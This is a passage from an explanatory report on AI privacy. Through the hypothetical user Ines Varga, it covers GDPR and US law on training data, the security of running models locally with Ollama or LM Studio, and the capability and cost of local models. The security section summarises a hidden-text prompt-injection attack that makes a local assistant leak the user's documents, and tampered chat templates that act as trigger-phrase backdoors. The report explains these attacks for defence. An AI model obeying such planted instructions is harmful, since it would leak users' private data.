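Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 at the Irish authority's request, then announced that it would start in May 2025. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it, but the court refused on 23 May 2025 after a preliminary review. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. The judges gave weight to Meta using only public posts by adults, removing some direct identifiers, and letting users object or make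 their posts private. No appeal was available in those urgent proceedings. In August 2025, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation because the matter was not urgent.

The Cologne ruling comes closest to endorsing this kind of training, but it was a quick decision about one company's plan. The safeguards the court relied on don't exist for someone like Ines, whose page was outside Meta's platforms and who never received a notice. The ruling also offers little support to a developer that trains on private chats.

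### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR that would make AI training easier. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One part of the package, which delayed some deadlines in the AI Act, a separate law on AI systems, has been in force since July 2026. The part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

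The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on that part on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new Article 88bis would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to use personal data for developing and running AI. Many already do this, so Cornelißen sees the article mainly as writing a disputed practice into law. People would keep their right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

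White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, and kept the present one. Under the proposal, information wouldn't necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The Council added rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, and safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data in training.

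The Austrian campaign group noyb calls the new article a "digital expropriation". In noyb's *AI* (2026), it argues that the text would presume that AI companies' interests come first, even over those of people who have never been their customers, and that the rights it mentions apply anyway. If that reading is right, the third step of the legitimate interests test would lose most of its force, and Ines would have to object after the fact to training she may never hear about. A narrower reading is possible, because the article still refers to the ground that contains the balancing test. Courts would probably have to settle the matter. (noyb says Germany supported the AI provision. Germany nevertheless voted against the Council's overall position, along with Austria and Estonia, according to Rudl.)

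The governments must negotiate any change to the law with the European Parliament, which has not adopted a position. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) described Parliament's camps as far apart in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, and noyb's *Ranking* counted more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions. Parliament was expected to decide in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, since the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the EPP, the largest party group, has halted the talks. Until the two sides agree, the existing GDPR applies.

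### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, only federal statutes that cover particular businesses and kinds of data. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. If Ines lived in the US and told her neurologist about the tremor, HIPAA would cover the record, but it generally wouldn't cover the same sentence typed into an ordinary chatbot. Other laws deal with credit reports, banks, video rentals and online services for children under 13. Stout argues that none of these laws treats a model's weights as a protected record, and that liability usually begins when a regulated business misuses or discloses information.

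The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap by acting against unfair or deceptive business practices. King and Saade cite two cases in which it made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models after the FTC accused it of misleading users about how it used their photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

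These orders are a stronger remedy than any European regulators have so far imposed on a major chatbot. But both companies had collected the data directly from users, and their models were fairly small and specialised. King and Saade think the FTC is unlikely to order deletion over scraped public data. A chatbot company that trained on conversations after promising not to would be a more plausible target.

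Around twenty states have their own general privacy laws. California's, the best known, applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and to some smaller ones that handle or sell a lot of personal data. Residents can find out what a business has collected about them, have some of it deleted, and stop the business from selling their data. The law has two large gaps for people whose data is used in training. It excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers only data that the business collected from the person. An advertisement like Ines's would probably fall into both gaps, while her chats would be covered.

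Stout writes that California's law doesn't expressly treat weights as personal information. That seems to conflict with AB 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, which says that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. California's wording therefore goes further than the EDPB's, at least for data the law covers. It is still unclear how a company would delete one person's chats from a trained model. Individuals can't sue to settle that question, because the law lets them sue only over certain data breaches and leaves other violations to the state.

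### Who is responsible for a downloaded model?

Running a downloaded model locally changes who is responsible for the prompts and answers, but the developer is still responsible for how the model was trained.

If Ines's clinic runs a model on its own server, the clinic is the controller for every patient record its staff enter. It needs a lawful basis, and must keep the records secure and answer patients' requests about prompts and outputs. It doesn't have to share the records with a cloud provider or agree with one on who is responsible for what. The Hamburg DPA sees no legal problem in storing the weights, but still says the clinic should use the developer's safeguards and add its own filters against extraction.

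The clinic may also have to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The Hamburg DPA says that unlawful training doesn't affect an organisation that later uses the model, but the EDPB disagrees if the weights still hold personal data. In that case, the organisation should make an appropriate check of the data sources and any ruling by a court or regulator. The check should be more thorough for riskier uses. Few open-weight developers publish their data sources, so a clinic can often do little more than search for rulings and record its efforts.

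The GDPR doesn't apply when a private individual uses data in a "purely personal or household activity". If Ines asks a model on her laptop about her own tremor or her mother's, she has no GDPR duties, such as a duty to give her mother a copy of the prompt.

The exemption doesn't cover work, so if Ines uses the model to write progress reports on her pupils, the GDPR applies to her as it would to a school. The Court of Justice has held that the exemption also doesn't cover putting other people's details on a public website or using a home security camera that films the street. Someone who fine-tunes a model on their friends' messages and publishes the weights would probably be a controller too. It is less clear whether the exemption protects someone who privately uses a model to identify strangers on a forum, though laws against stalking and harassment can still apply.

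The exemption covers Ines but not the companies whose services she uses. If she asks the same question through a cloud chatbot, the provider still has its full duties. If she runs the model on her laptop instead, no company holds her chat history, so there is no company from which she can demand it.

### Where a legal order stops

Data protection law has the most effect on companies that a regulator can find and punish. Under the GDPR, fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for harm. This gives developers a reason to filter their data before training and providers a reason to delete chats on time. But fines and compensation come after a breach, so they can't undo the disclosure if a model has given Ines's number to a stranger.

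Erasure is even harder once the weights have been published. If they contain personal data, the GDPR may require the developer to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that Ines wants her number erased, but the developer usually doesn't know who those controllers are. Many people with copies will be private users outside the GDPR's reach, and others may be in countries where a European regulator has no practical power. Their copies will still contain her number even if she wins her case.

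## What does running a model locally protect, and what does it leave exposed?

If Ines Varga runs a downloaded model on her laptop, she can keep her question about the tremor off a company's servers. The question's privacy then depends on the laptop and the program that runs the model. She still can't remove her phone number from copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

### From the keyboard to the disk

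Many people run models with a program such as LM Studio or Ollama. Both rely on llama.cpp, free software that does the model's arithmetic. A question typed into one of them takes this path:

1. The program loads the weights from a file on the disk into memory. The usual format, GGUF, also stores the model's list of tokens and a chat template, a small piece of code that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects.
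2. Ines types her question. The program uses the template to combine it with any earlier messages.
3. llama.cpp computes the answer, while the conversation stays in memory.
4. The program displays the answer and often saves the conversation to the disk.

Ollama runs the model in a separate server program, but the server is normally on the same laptop. It accepts connections at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself.

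### What the provider no longer has

If none of these steps uses the internet, no provider has a log that its staff can read or add to a training set. The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations could not have covered a chat on Ines's laptop. If the company behind LM Studio filed for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did in October 2026, it would have no local chats to sell.

Running a model locally also keeps its answers off the network, where an eavesdropper can learn something about them even if they're encrypted. Encryption hides the words of a cloud chat but not the size and timing of the data packets. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Weiss and colleagues, who used the lengths of the tokens in encrypted chatbot traffic to reconstruct 27% of the answers and infer the topic of 53%.

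Olejnik, in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, adds that users can hardly verify a company's promise not to train on their chats, and that policies can change. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, makes much the same case for local copies. Both are right about the risk from the provider. But Olejnik also writes that "no third party can access" data in a local model, which is true only if the program and the laptop prevent outside access, and researchers found many cases in 2025 and 2026 where they failed to do so.

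### Connections that local programs still make

In its privacy policy, LM Studio (2026) says that local chats and documents never leave the device. When the app checks for updates, it sends its version, the operating system and the user's IP address. It also connects to the internet when the user searches for or downloads a model. According to Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company can't see local prompts but may collect details such as the app version and the number of requests. The policy doesn't specify whether that number includes requests to local models.

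The record of a model download reveals much less than a chat log, but if Ines downloaded a model fine-tuned on questions about Parkinson's disease, someone who saw the record might guess why she wanted it.

A bigger risk is using the cloud by mistake. Both programs now offer models that run on remote machines, so Ines could pick one from a program she thinks of as local and send her question to a data centre. Both companies promise not to keep such prompts after answering them. LM Studio's cloud features cost money, which makes them harder to use by accident.

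Web search has the same effect. LM Studio counts it as a cloud service because the search terms go to a search provider even when the model runs on the laptop. A search for "left hand tremor piano teacher Parkinson's" contains most of what Ines wanted to keep private.

A local assistant with web access can still follow hostile instructions hidden in a page, as a hosted one can. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* demonstrates this on Ollama's desktop app. A user asks about an online guide that contains instructions in tiny white text on a white background. The model follows them and adds text from the user's earlier documents to a web address on the attacker's site. The app opens the address without asking the user, and the attacker reads that text in the site's logs. PromptArmor reported the problem to Ollama in December 2025, followed up four times, and had received no reply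 when it published the attack in May 2026.

### Model servers open to the internet

Someone who wants to use their home model from a phone or an office can open Ollama's server to the internet by changing one setting. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so anyone who finds the server can use it too.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries. That is a total over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found 32,723 on 4 July 2026. An earlier count, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, came to about 10,600 after leaving out machines that looked like decoys for attracting hackers. The number open at any one time is therefore probably in the tens of thousands, although Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) puts it at about 300,000.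 (Cyera, a security company, also describes Ollama as open to every network by default. SentinelLABS found the opposite.)

An open server lets strangers run the model at the owner's expense, and some also reveal prompts. In March 2025, UpGuard (2025) found about 400 open llama.cpp servers, of which 117 let anyone read the latest prompts. Most of these were tests, including 50 with the same stock physics question and 44 with no prompt. But three contained long sexual role-plays, and a stranger could have read each of the 952 different messages that two of those servers processed in a day.

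Cyera also found a way to steal prompts from open Ollama servers. An attacker uploads a model file labeled as containing far more data than it does. When the server converts the file, it reads past the end of the real data and copies whatever is next in its memory into the new model. The copied data can include other people's conversations and passwords. The attacker then has the server send the new model to their own machine. The attack takes three requests and no password. Ollama fixed this in version 0.17.1, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

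That attack can't reach a laptop with the default setting from the internet. But web pages run their own code in the browser, and a browser on the same laptop can connect to 127.0.0.1, so programs have to check which pages may contact them. In 2025, Ollama's desktop app had a flaw in this check. Red Hot Cyber's *A critical bug in Ollama allows for model replacement attacks* (2025) reports that a malicious website could read a visitor's chats and replace their models. Ollama fixed the flaw in the next version. Itach and Luz's *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (2026) describes a similar flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for setting up an AI agent. A single visit to a malicious page could give an attacker control of the agent's local model server.

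Users therefore need to install updates, but The Hacker News reports that Ollama's Windows updater didn't check whether an update really came from Ollama, and that this was still unfixed in May 2026. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would first have to take control of the connection to the update server, which is hard. The researchers advised people to switch off automatic updates, so Windows users who followed this advice had to download each new version by hand.

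### Unsafe model files

Model files can also be dangerous, because an older format, pickle, can contain commands that the computer runs when someone loads the file. *SafePickle* (2026) cites earlier work in which 95% of the malicious models found on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used this format. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* (2026) describes files on the site that ran an attacker's commands when loaded. In May 2026, Ali found one that read sensitive files and connected to outside servers (*Malicious ML Model Report*, 2026). Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

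Scanners miss some malicious models. Early in 2025, ReversingLabs found two that had got past Hugging Face's scanner. The site removed them quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

GGUF files are safer because they consist mostly of numbers and descriptions of those numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues ran more than 12 million tests with altered GGUF files, and none crashed the loading software or got a damaged model past its checks. Cyera's attack used a GGUF file, but it targeted the part of Ollama that converts models.

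Someone can still tamper with the chat template inside a GGUF file. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* explains that a changed template can add hidden instructions whenever the user types a certain phrase, while the model otherwise behaves normally. On an offline laptop, those instructions could make the model give Ines bad advice about her tremor, but they couldn't send her question to anyone. If the model had web access, they could also tell it to send her question to someone. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that Pillar's original research didn't demonstrate widespread abuse. Downloading models from their original developer avoids most of these problems.

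### What stays on the laptop

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested what an investigator could recover from a computer after someone had used a local model. Murtuza ran ten prompts through each program on Windows and Linux, shut the machine down and searched a copy of the disk. The software dated from August 2025.

| Program | What he recovered |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | All the prompts and answers, with times |
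| Ollama, with prompts typed at its command line | All the prompts, but not the answers |
| llama.cpp, with the prompt in the command that starts it | The prompts, from the system's record of typed commands |
| llama.cpp, with prompts typed during a session | None of the prompts |

LM Studio saves chats as ordinary readable files. It also keeps copies of attached documents, which can remain after the user deletes the chat. If Ines attached a letter from her neurologist, deleting both the chat and the original letter might still leave a copy. A backup service that uploads her home folder would also copy her chats to a company's servers.

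Murtuza assumed that the disk was not encrypted. Full-disk encryption would protect Ines's chats if a thief took her laptop while it was switched off and didn't know the password. It wouldn't help if the laptop was unlocked.

Deleting files also doesn't clear the laptop's memory. Ibrahim and colleagues found 13 or 14 readable copies of a prompt in memory after the model had answered it, because the software copies the text at several stages and doesn't wipe the old copies. An attacker would need a program running under Ines's account to read them, and that program could probably open her saved chats anyway, so the copies matter more to someone who has turned off chat history. Quitting the model software releases them, but the operating system may already have written parts of its memory to disk.

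Courts can demand local records too. Police with a warrant can search the laptop, and if Ines claimed compensation for a hand injury, the other side could ask for her chats as it could her letters. Deleting them after the dispute began could get her into trouble. Murtuza, who wrote his paper to help investigators, warns that such chats can reveal more than a diary and says warrants should be specific about them. But a request for Ines's local chats has to go to her or to whoever has her laptop, so she would normally know about it and could object. When a court orders a chatbot company to hand over millions of conversations, most of the people who wrote them get no say.

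### A shared server at the clinic

If Ines's clinic runs one model on its own server for all its staff, no outside provider sees the prompts, but the clinic's administrators may. LM Studio's server, for example, logs each request along with the time and the address of the computer that sent it.

Staff who share a server may also be able to see each other's prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a logged-in user of a llama.cpp server could load another user's saved conversation, succeeding in all 200 attempts. They reported the flaw to the software's maintainers. They also had twelve users take turns on one server, then searched its memory and found prompts from 11 of them. A modified version that wiped some of the memory reduced the recovered text from 10.8 to 3.35 megabytes but still exposed 11 users.

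The server can also leak prompts through its cache, which stores calculations for the start of recent prompts so that it can respond faster to a new prompt that begins the same way. A receptionist could send "Summarise this letter about Ines Varga" and measure the delay to find out whether a colleague had recently sent a prompt with that opening. In the tests, the delay distinguished the two cases perfectly, even over an ordinary internet connection. The receptionist would have to guess the wording, though, which is easier if the clinic uses standard forms. Giving each user a separate cache would prevent this but lose some of the speed.

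Running a model locally on a work laptop doesn't hide its use from the employer. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes monitoring tools that can log when a program starts and which servers it contacts. The employer also owns the disk that stores the chats.

### How to check that nothing leaves

Ines can check her own set-up in three stages:

1. **Disconnect.** She downloads the program and a model, turns off the Wi-Fi, restarts the program and asks a question. If she gets an answer, the model runs on her laptop. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* lists chatting, reading documents and running a local server as functions that work this way.
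2. **Block.** The first test doesn't rule out that the program stores something and sends it once she reconnects. A firewall rule can block its outgoing connections permanently. The rule has to cover every part of the program, including Ollama's separate server, but should allow connections within the laptop.
3. **Watch.** A traffic recorder such as Wireshark, which Murtuza used in his tests, shows which addresses the laptop contacts and how much it sends. Encryption usually hides the contents, but the amount is still informative. If Ines attaches a book of about a megabyte and the program sends only a few kilobytes, it hasn't uploaded the book.

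Watching is the weakest of these checks, because it covers only the time she is recording and could miss a short summary of her question among the other data. It is most useful for learning what a program does before she blocks it. She should repeat the checks after an update, since a new version may add cloud features.

The safest arrangement is a computer that never goes online, with programs and models copied over on a USB stick. It would miss security updates, but most of the attacks described here need a connection to get in or to send anything out.

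### What published code and published weights prove

Anyone can read the source code of llama.cpp and Ollama and see what the programs send and where. That is better evidence than a privacy policy, but it applies only to the version someone has read. Most people download a finished program instead of building it themselves, so they have to trust that its maker built it from the published code. LM Studio includes llama.cpp, but reading llama.cpp's code doesn't reveal what the rest of LM Studio does. Published code can also contain serious mistakes that nobody notices for a long time, as Ollama's did.

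A model's weights are numbers, so only the software that runs them can open a network connection or save a chat. Publishing the weights lets people run the model without its developer and check that two copies are identical. It doesn't prove what data the developer trained on or which personal details the model memorised. There are also billions of weights, so nobody can read through them to check whether the developer trained the model to behave differently on certain prompts.

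Running a Chinese open-weight model locally is very different from using its maker's app. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute listed two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, as training on users' inputs by default and publishing the weights of their most advanced models. DeepSeek can train on conversations typed into its app, and it could lose them in a breach or have to give them to the Chinese authorities. It receives nothing from someone who runs the same weights on a disconnected laptop. The model still has any biases it got in training, and if another company hosts it, that company receives the prompts.

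### The people in the training data

Running a model locally protects the user and anyone they write about. If Ines asks about her mother's illness, the question stays on her laptop. Local use does not protect the people whose details the developer trained on, including Ines herself if her old web page was in the data.

Publishing the weights may even make those people's details easier to extract, because no company can filter the model's answers or close an attacker's account. If extracting a four-token phone number takes about 3,000 attempts, a computer that generates 40 tokens a second can make them all in about five minutes. The attacker could also have the software list the most probable numbers instead of making repeated attempts, but would still have to work out which one is right.

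People who run a model locally also lose the provider's safeguards against misuse, and WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the safeguards trained into open-weight models have recently become much easier to remove.

Ines adds little to this risk by downloading a model for her own questions. The risk begins when the developer publishes the weights, because someone needs only one public copy to search for her number. If she went back to a cloud chatbot, that copy would still be available, and a company would also have her question.

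## What does local use cost in ability, hardware and effort?

Ines Varga can only run a model that fits in her laptop's memory. Ordinary laptops can run only fairly small models, which store less factual information and make more mistakes than the models behind the leading chatbots. A more expensive computer can run a better model, but the largest open-weight models need servers that cost well over $100,000.

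### How much memory a model needs

To answer at a reasonable speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in memory. The space they take up is easy to work out:

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from August 2026, has about 27 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 54 GB of memory, far more than most laptops have, so people use compressed copies. Rounding every weight to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, reduces the total to 13.5 GB.

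Four bits can represent 16 values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.8 to 0.7, the software can store each one to the nearest tenth, so 0.437 becomes 0.4. It also has to store each group's scale, and it often keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. One popular "4-bit" copy of Qwen3.8-27B is 17.7 GB, or more than 5 bits per weight.

The program also needs working memory. It saves intermediate results for every token in the conversation to avoid recomputing them, and these take up more space as the conversation gets longer. Pinggy's *Best Local LLM Tools and Models in 2026* (2026), a software company's guide, puts the total for Qwen3.8-27B at 16 to 19 GB. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights, the formula gives 58.5 GB and the guide gives about 66 GB.

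Rounding to 4 bits does little harm. Unsloth, which makes many of these compressed copies, tested an older Google model with 27 billion weights, according to Pinggy. The model scored 71.5% on a general knowledge test at 4 bits, 70.9% at 3 bits and 68.7% at 2 bits. But a multiple-choice test can miss some of the damage. When Unsloth compared two 2-bit copies of Qwen3.8-27B with the original, the larger copy matched it over 32 tokens about 25% of the time, and the smaller one less than 10%. Different wording isn't always worse, but errors can build up over a long task, and Unsloth advises against using 1-bit copies as agents.

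### Why memory also limits speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the weights from memory again. It usually spends more time waiting for the weights than calculating with them, so the maximum speed is roughly:

tokens per second = gigabytes the memory can deliver per second ÷ gigabytes read per token

Apple's M5 Max laptop chip can read 614 GB per second. Running the 17.7 GB copy of Qwen3.8-27B, it could generate at most about 35 tokens per second. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second would generate fewer than six.

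Many newer models avoid this problem with a design called a mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, plus one that it always uses (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*). It has about 35 billion main weights but uses only 3.8 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, the computer reads about 1.9 GB for each token, but it still needs room for all 17.5 GB because the next token may need different experts.

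*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports speeds for Apple's previous chip, the M4 Max. An ordinary model with 70 billion weights writes 8 to 12 tokens per second. The larger gpt-oss-120b writes 40 to 60 because it uses only 5.1 billion weights per token. Both slow down by 30% to 50% once the conversation passes about 10,000 tokens.

Ten tokens per second is faster than most people read, so it's fine for a short answer. That speed is much less comfortable with a model that reasons at length before answering. Inkling Small, an open-weight model from the US company Thinking Machines, wrote about 24,000 tokens per task in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. At 35 tokens per second, that would take more than 11 minutes.

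Users can often switch the reasoning off, but the answers get worse. In an April test by Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5 27B wrote a quarter as many tokens without reasoning, and its score fell from 42 to 37. The newer Qwen3.8-27B fell from 303 to 262 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which uses a different scale. Without reasoning, it scored about the same as K2 Horizon 7B, a model a quarter of its size.

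### What each kind of computer can run

Reports that open-weight models have nearly caught up with ChatGPT don't apply to the models that run on a laptop, though people often assume they do. The table lists reported memory for the first four models and memory calculated with the 4-bit formula, which excludes working memory, for the last two.

| Computer | Price | Example | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
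| Ordinary laptop, 16 GB | Many people already own one | Gemma 4 12B | 7–8 GB |
| PC with a top gaming card | Under $2,500 for the card alone in 2025 | Qwen3.8-27B | 16–19 GB |
| Laptop or workstation, 128 GB | Probably $5,000 or more | gpt-oss-120b | About 66 GB |
| The same | The same | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 97–115 GB |
| Small server | At least $30,000 for three cards | GLM-5.3 Flash | 160 GB |
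| Large server | At least $150,000 for 15 cards | Qwen3.8 2.4T | 1,200 GB |

The card prices come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and from *Privacy vs Power*, a 2025 article by the US research company Galois. *Privacy vs Power* lists server cards with 80 GB of memory at $10,000 or more each. The $5,000 laptop price is an early 2026 figure from Tunguz (2026), an investor, and a laptop with 128 GB of memory may well cost more.

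Phones can only run the smallest models. At 4 bits, four billion weights take up 2 GB, which leaves room for other apps on a recent phone. Small models are improving quickly, though. In early December, K2 Horizon 7B, whose weights need only about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, scored 256 in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, slightly above Google's Gemma 4 31B at 253.

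Qwen4-35B-A3B needs hardware somewhere between an ordinary laptop and an expensive one. The headline of 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the model runs in 18 GB of memory, which is barely more than its weights need at 4 bits. Faisal reports that it also has about 20.5 billion weights in a separate lookup table. A computer with 24 or 32 GB would be safer.

Some software can also fit a large model onto a cheaper machine. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses about 6 billion of its 125 billion weights per token. A free program called Strata keeps the model's experts in a PC's ordinary memory, copies the most used ones to the graphics card, and leaves the model's lookup table on the disk. Its developers report that it generates 53 tokens per second with a 3-bit copy of the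 model on a gaming PC with 64 GB of memory and a 12 GB graphics card.

A server can run the largest models quickly. Qwen3.8 2.4T uses 95 billion weights per token, or 47.5 GB at 4 bits. Server cards can read roughly 2,000 to 3,000 GB per second, so one user could get about 40 to 60 tokens per second if the cards work one after another. The server can also read the weights once to serve several users at the same time, which is a large part of why cloud services are cheap.

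### How many months behind?

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the old leader, not just close to it.

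Epoch AI thinks these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models. In a later study of cybersecurity skills, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was six to seven months.

Those figures are for models that mostly need a server. For models that run on a single gaming card, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025, and warned that it might be longer in real use. More recent scores fit that estimate. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a score of 144 for that model, which came out in February 2026 and is about the right size for a gaming card. The best closed model passed that score at the end of March 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the small model was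 about 11 months behind at release. The best model now scores 173, and someone still using the February model is about 20 months behind.

The gap in scores between open-weight and closed models depends on the size of the open-weight model. On the September 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gave the closed models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each, and the open-weight models GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 2.4T 42 and 40. 智东西 reports that on the harder version in use by December, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20, compared with 28 for GPT-6 Luna, a closed model that is not OpenAI's best.

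Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, tying with GPT-5.6 Luna and coming within a point of models many times its size. The same model scored 20 in December because the test had changed, so scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. These tests also normally use the full model, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a 4-bit copy loses one to three points.

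### Which jobs a local model can do

Local models are most useful when the user supplies the information. If Ines pastes in her neurologist's letter and asks for a plain summary, the model needs good language skills but relatively few facts of its own. The same applies to rewriting an email, turning notes into a draft or finding a date in a contract. Gemma 4 12B accepts audio, so it can also transcribe speech, and it fits on a 16 GB laptop.

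The published tests mostly cover harder work, so there's much less evidence on these everyday jobs. Ines should try a model on ten of her own documents before she relies on it. The clinic has a particular reason to check, because a small model may miss what makes a text sensitive. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model with four billion weights protected patients' privacy less well than GPT-5.5 did when rewriting their records.

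Questions that the model must answer from memory go much worse. Artificial Analysis asks models for facts without letting them look anything up. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right and about a quarter wrong, and mostly declined to answer the rest. Inkling Small got 31% right and about 39% wrong, so more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Inkling Small has 276 billion weights, and a model small enough for an ordinary laptop would probably know even less. This matters to Ines because answering "Could this tremor be Parkinson's?" takes medical knowledge that her prompt doesn't contain.

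No model has information about events after its training ended unless someone gives it new text. A local program can search the web, but then the search terms leave the laptop.

Small models have become quite good at short programming jobs. Thinking Machines reports that its Inkling 2 Mini, which needs 17 to 18 GB, solved 79.2% of the problems in a standard bug-fixing test, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 77.8%. In the blog post *Local Models Within Reach*, msuiche recalls that local agents "fell apart past two steps" in August 2025 and argues that they are now the better choice for many jobs.

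That seems too optimistic for long professional tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. The best closed model passed 10.8% of attempts, while the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 passed 0.4% and none. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless judge both open models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay closed developers for. Both are also far too big to run on a laptop. An accountant couldn't safely leave a tax return to any of these models, but the closed ones would get more of it right.

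Questions about long documents can be just as hard. Artificial Analysis ran a test on 100 professional PDFs with tables, charts and footnotes, giving credit only for answers that met every criterion, and GPT-6 Astra earned credit on 33.2% of tasks. It is reasonable to use a local model to find one date in a contract, but probably not to compare the exclusions in five insurance policies.

### A trial with restricted information

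Galois describes an intern's attempt to use local models for a government contractor in 2025. The job was to turn a written description of a system into a simple simulator. Much of the material was classified or controlled, so the intern couldn't send it to an ordinary cloud service.

The original plan was to work directly from a PDF with diagrams. In early tests, cloud models read both the diagrams and the text inside them. Local models with 70 billion weights could describe the shape of a diagram but couldn't extract its text. They also failed to follow instructions, wrote invalid code, and often spent as much time correcting the format of their output as solving the problem.

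The intern got better results with more detailed instructions, and with software that restricted the model to tokens that fitted the required format. This guaranteed correct formatting but not useful content, so the model also had to plan in ordinary language first. Fine-tuning might have helped, but somebody would have had to label at least a few hundred examples by hand.

Galois eventually decided that supervising the models took at least as long as writing the code. The team instead built a small programming language that let people write the simulators faster. This was one project with models that are now more than a year old, and a current model would probably do better. But it shows why an organisation with secret data should include staff time in the cost, even if the model is free.

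### What one person would pay

If Gemma 4 12B on her current laptop is good enough for Ines, she pays almost nothing extra. A laptop that draws 100 watts for an hour a day uses about 37 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $11 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose she wants Qwen3.8-27B and buys a $5,000 laptop instead of a $1,200 one. The extra $3,800 would pay for a $20 monthly chatbot subscription for nearly 16 years. If she replaces her laptop every four years, running the model locally costs about $2,900 more than the subscription over that time, and the subscription would give her a better model. Buying a new computer for privacy is expensive for someone who asks a few questions a day.

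The calculation is different for people who use agents all day and pay by the token. Tunguz used about 20 million tokens on an average day with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model running on someone else's servers. At the roughly $9 per million tokens he estimated for leading closed models, a $5,000 laptop would pay for itself in 28 days, but he wasn't paying those prices. At 35 tokens per second, a laptop could also write only about 3 million tokens a day, although it can read text faster. And he chose the small model partly because it matched a much larger closed model on one science test, which is weak evidence that it could do the same work.

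### What an office of 50 would pay

A clinic can share one server among all its staff. The table compares three years of subscriptions with two servers, one running Qwen3.8-27B on a single 80 GB card and one running GLM-5.3 Flash on four. The calculation assumes:

- Subscriptions cost $30 per person per month.
- The rest of the server costs $5,000 for the small model and $15,000 for the large one.
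- The servers draw an average of 0.5 and 1.5 kilowatts day and night, at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- An administrator spends four hours a week on the server, at $60 an hour.

| Cost over three years | Subscriptions | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $0 | $15,000 | $55,000 |
| Electricity | $0 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Upkeep | $0 | $37,000 | $37,000 |
| Total | $54,000 | $56,000 | $104,000 |

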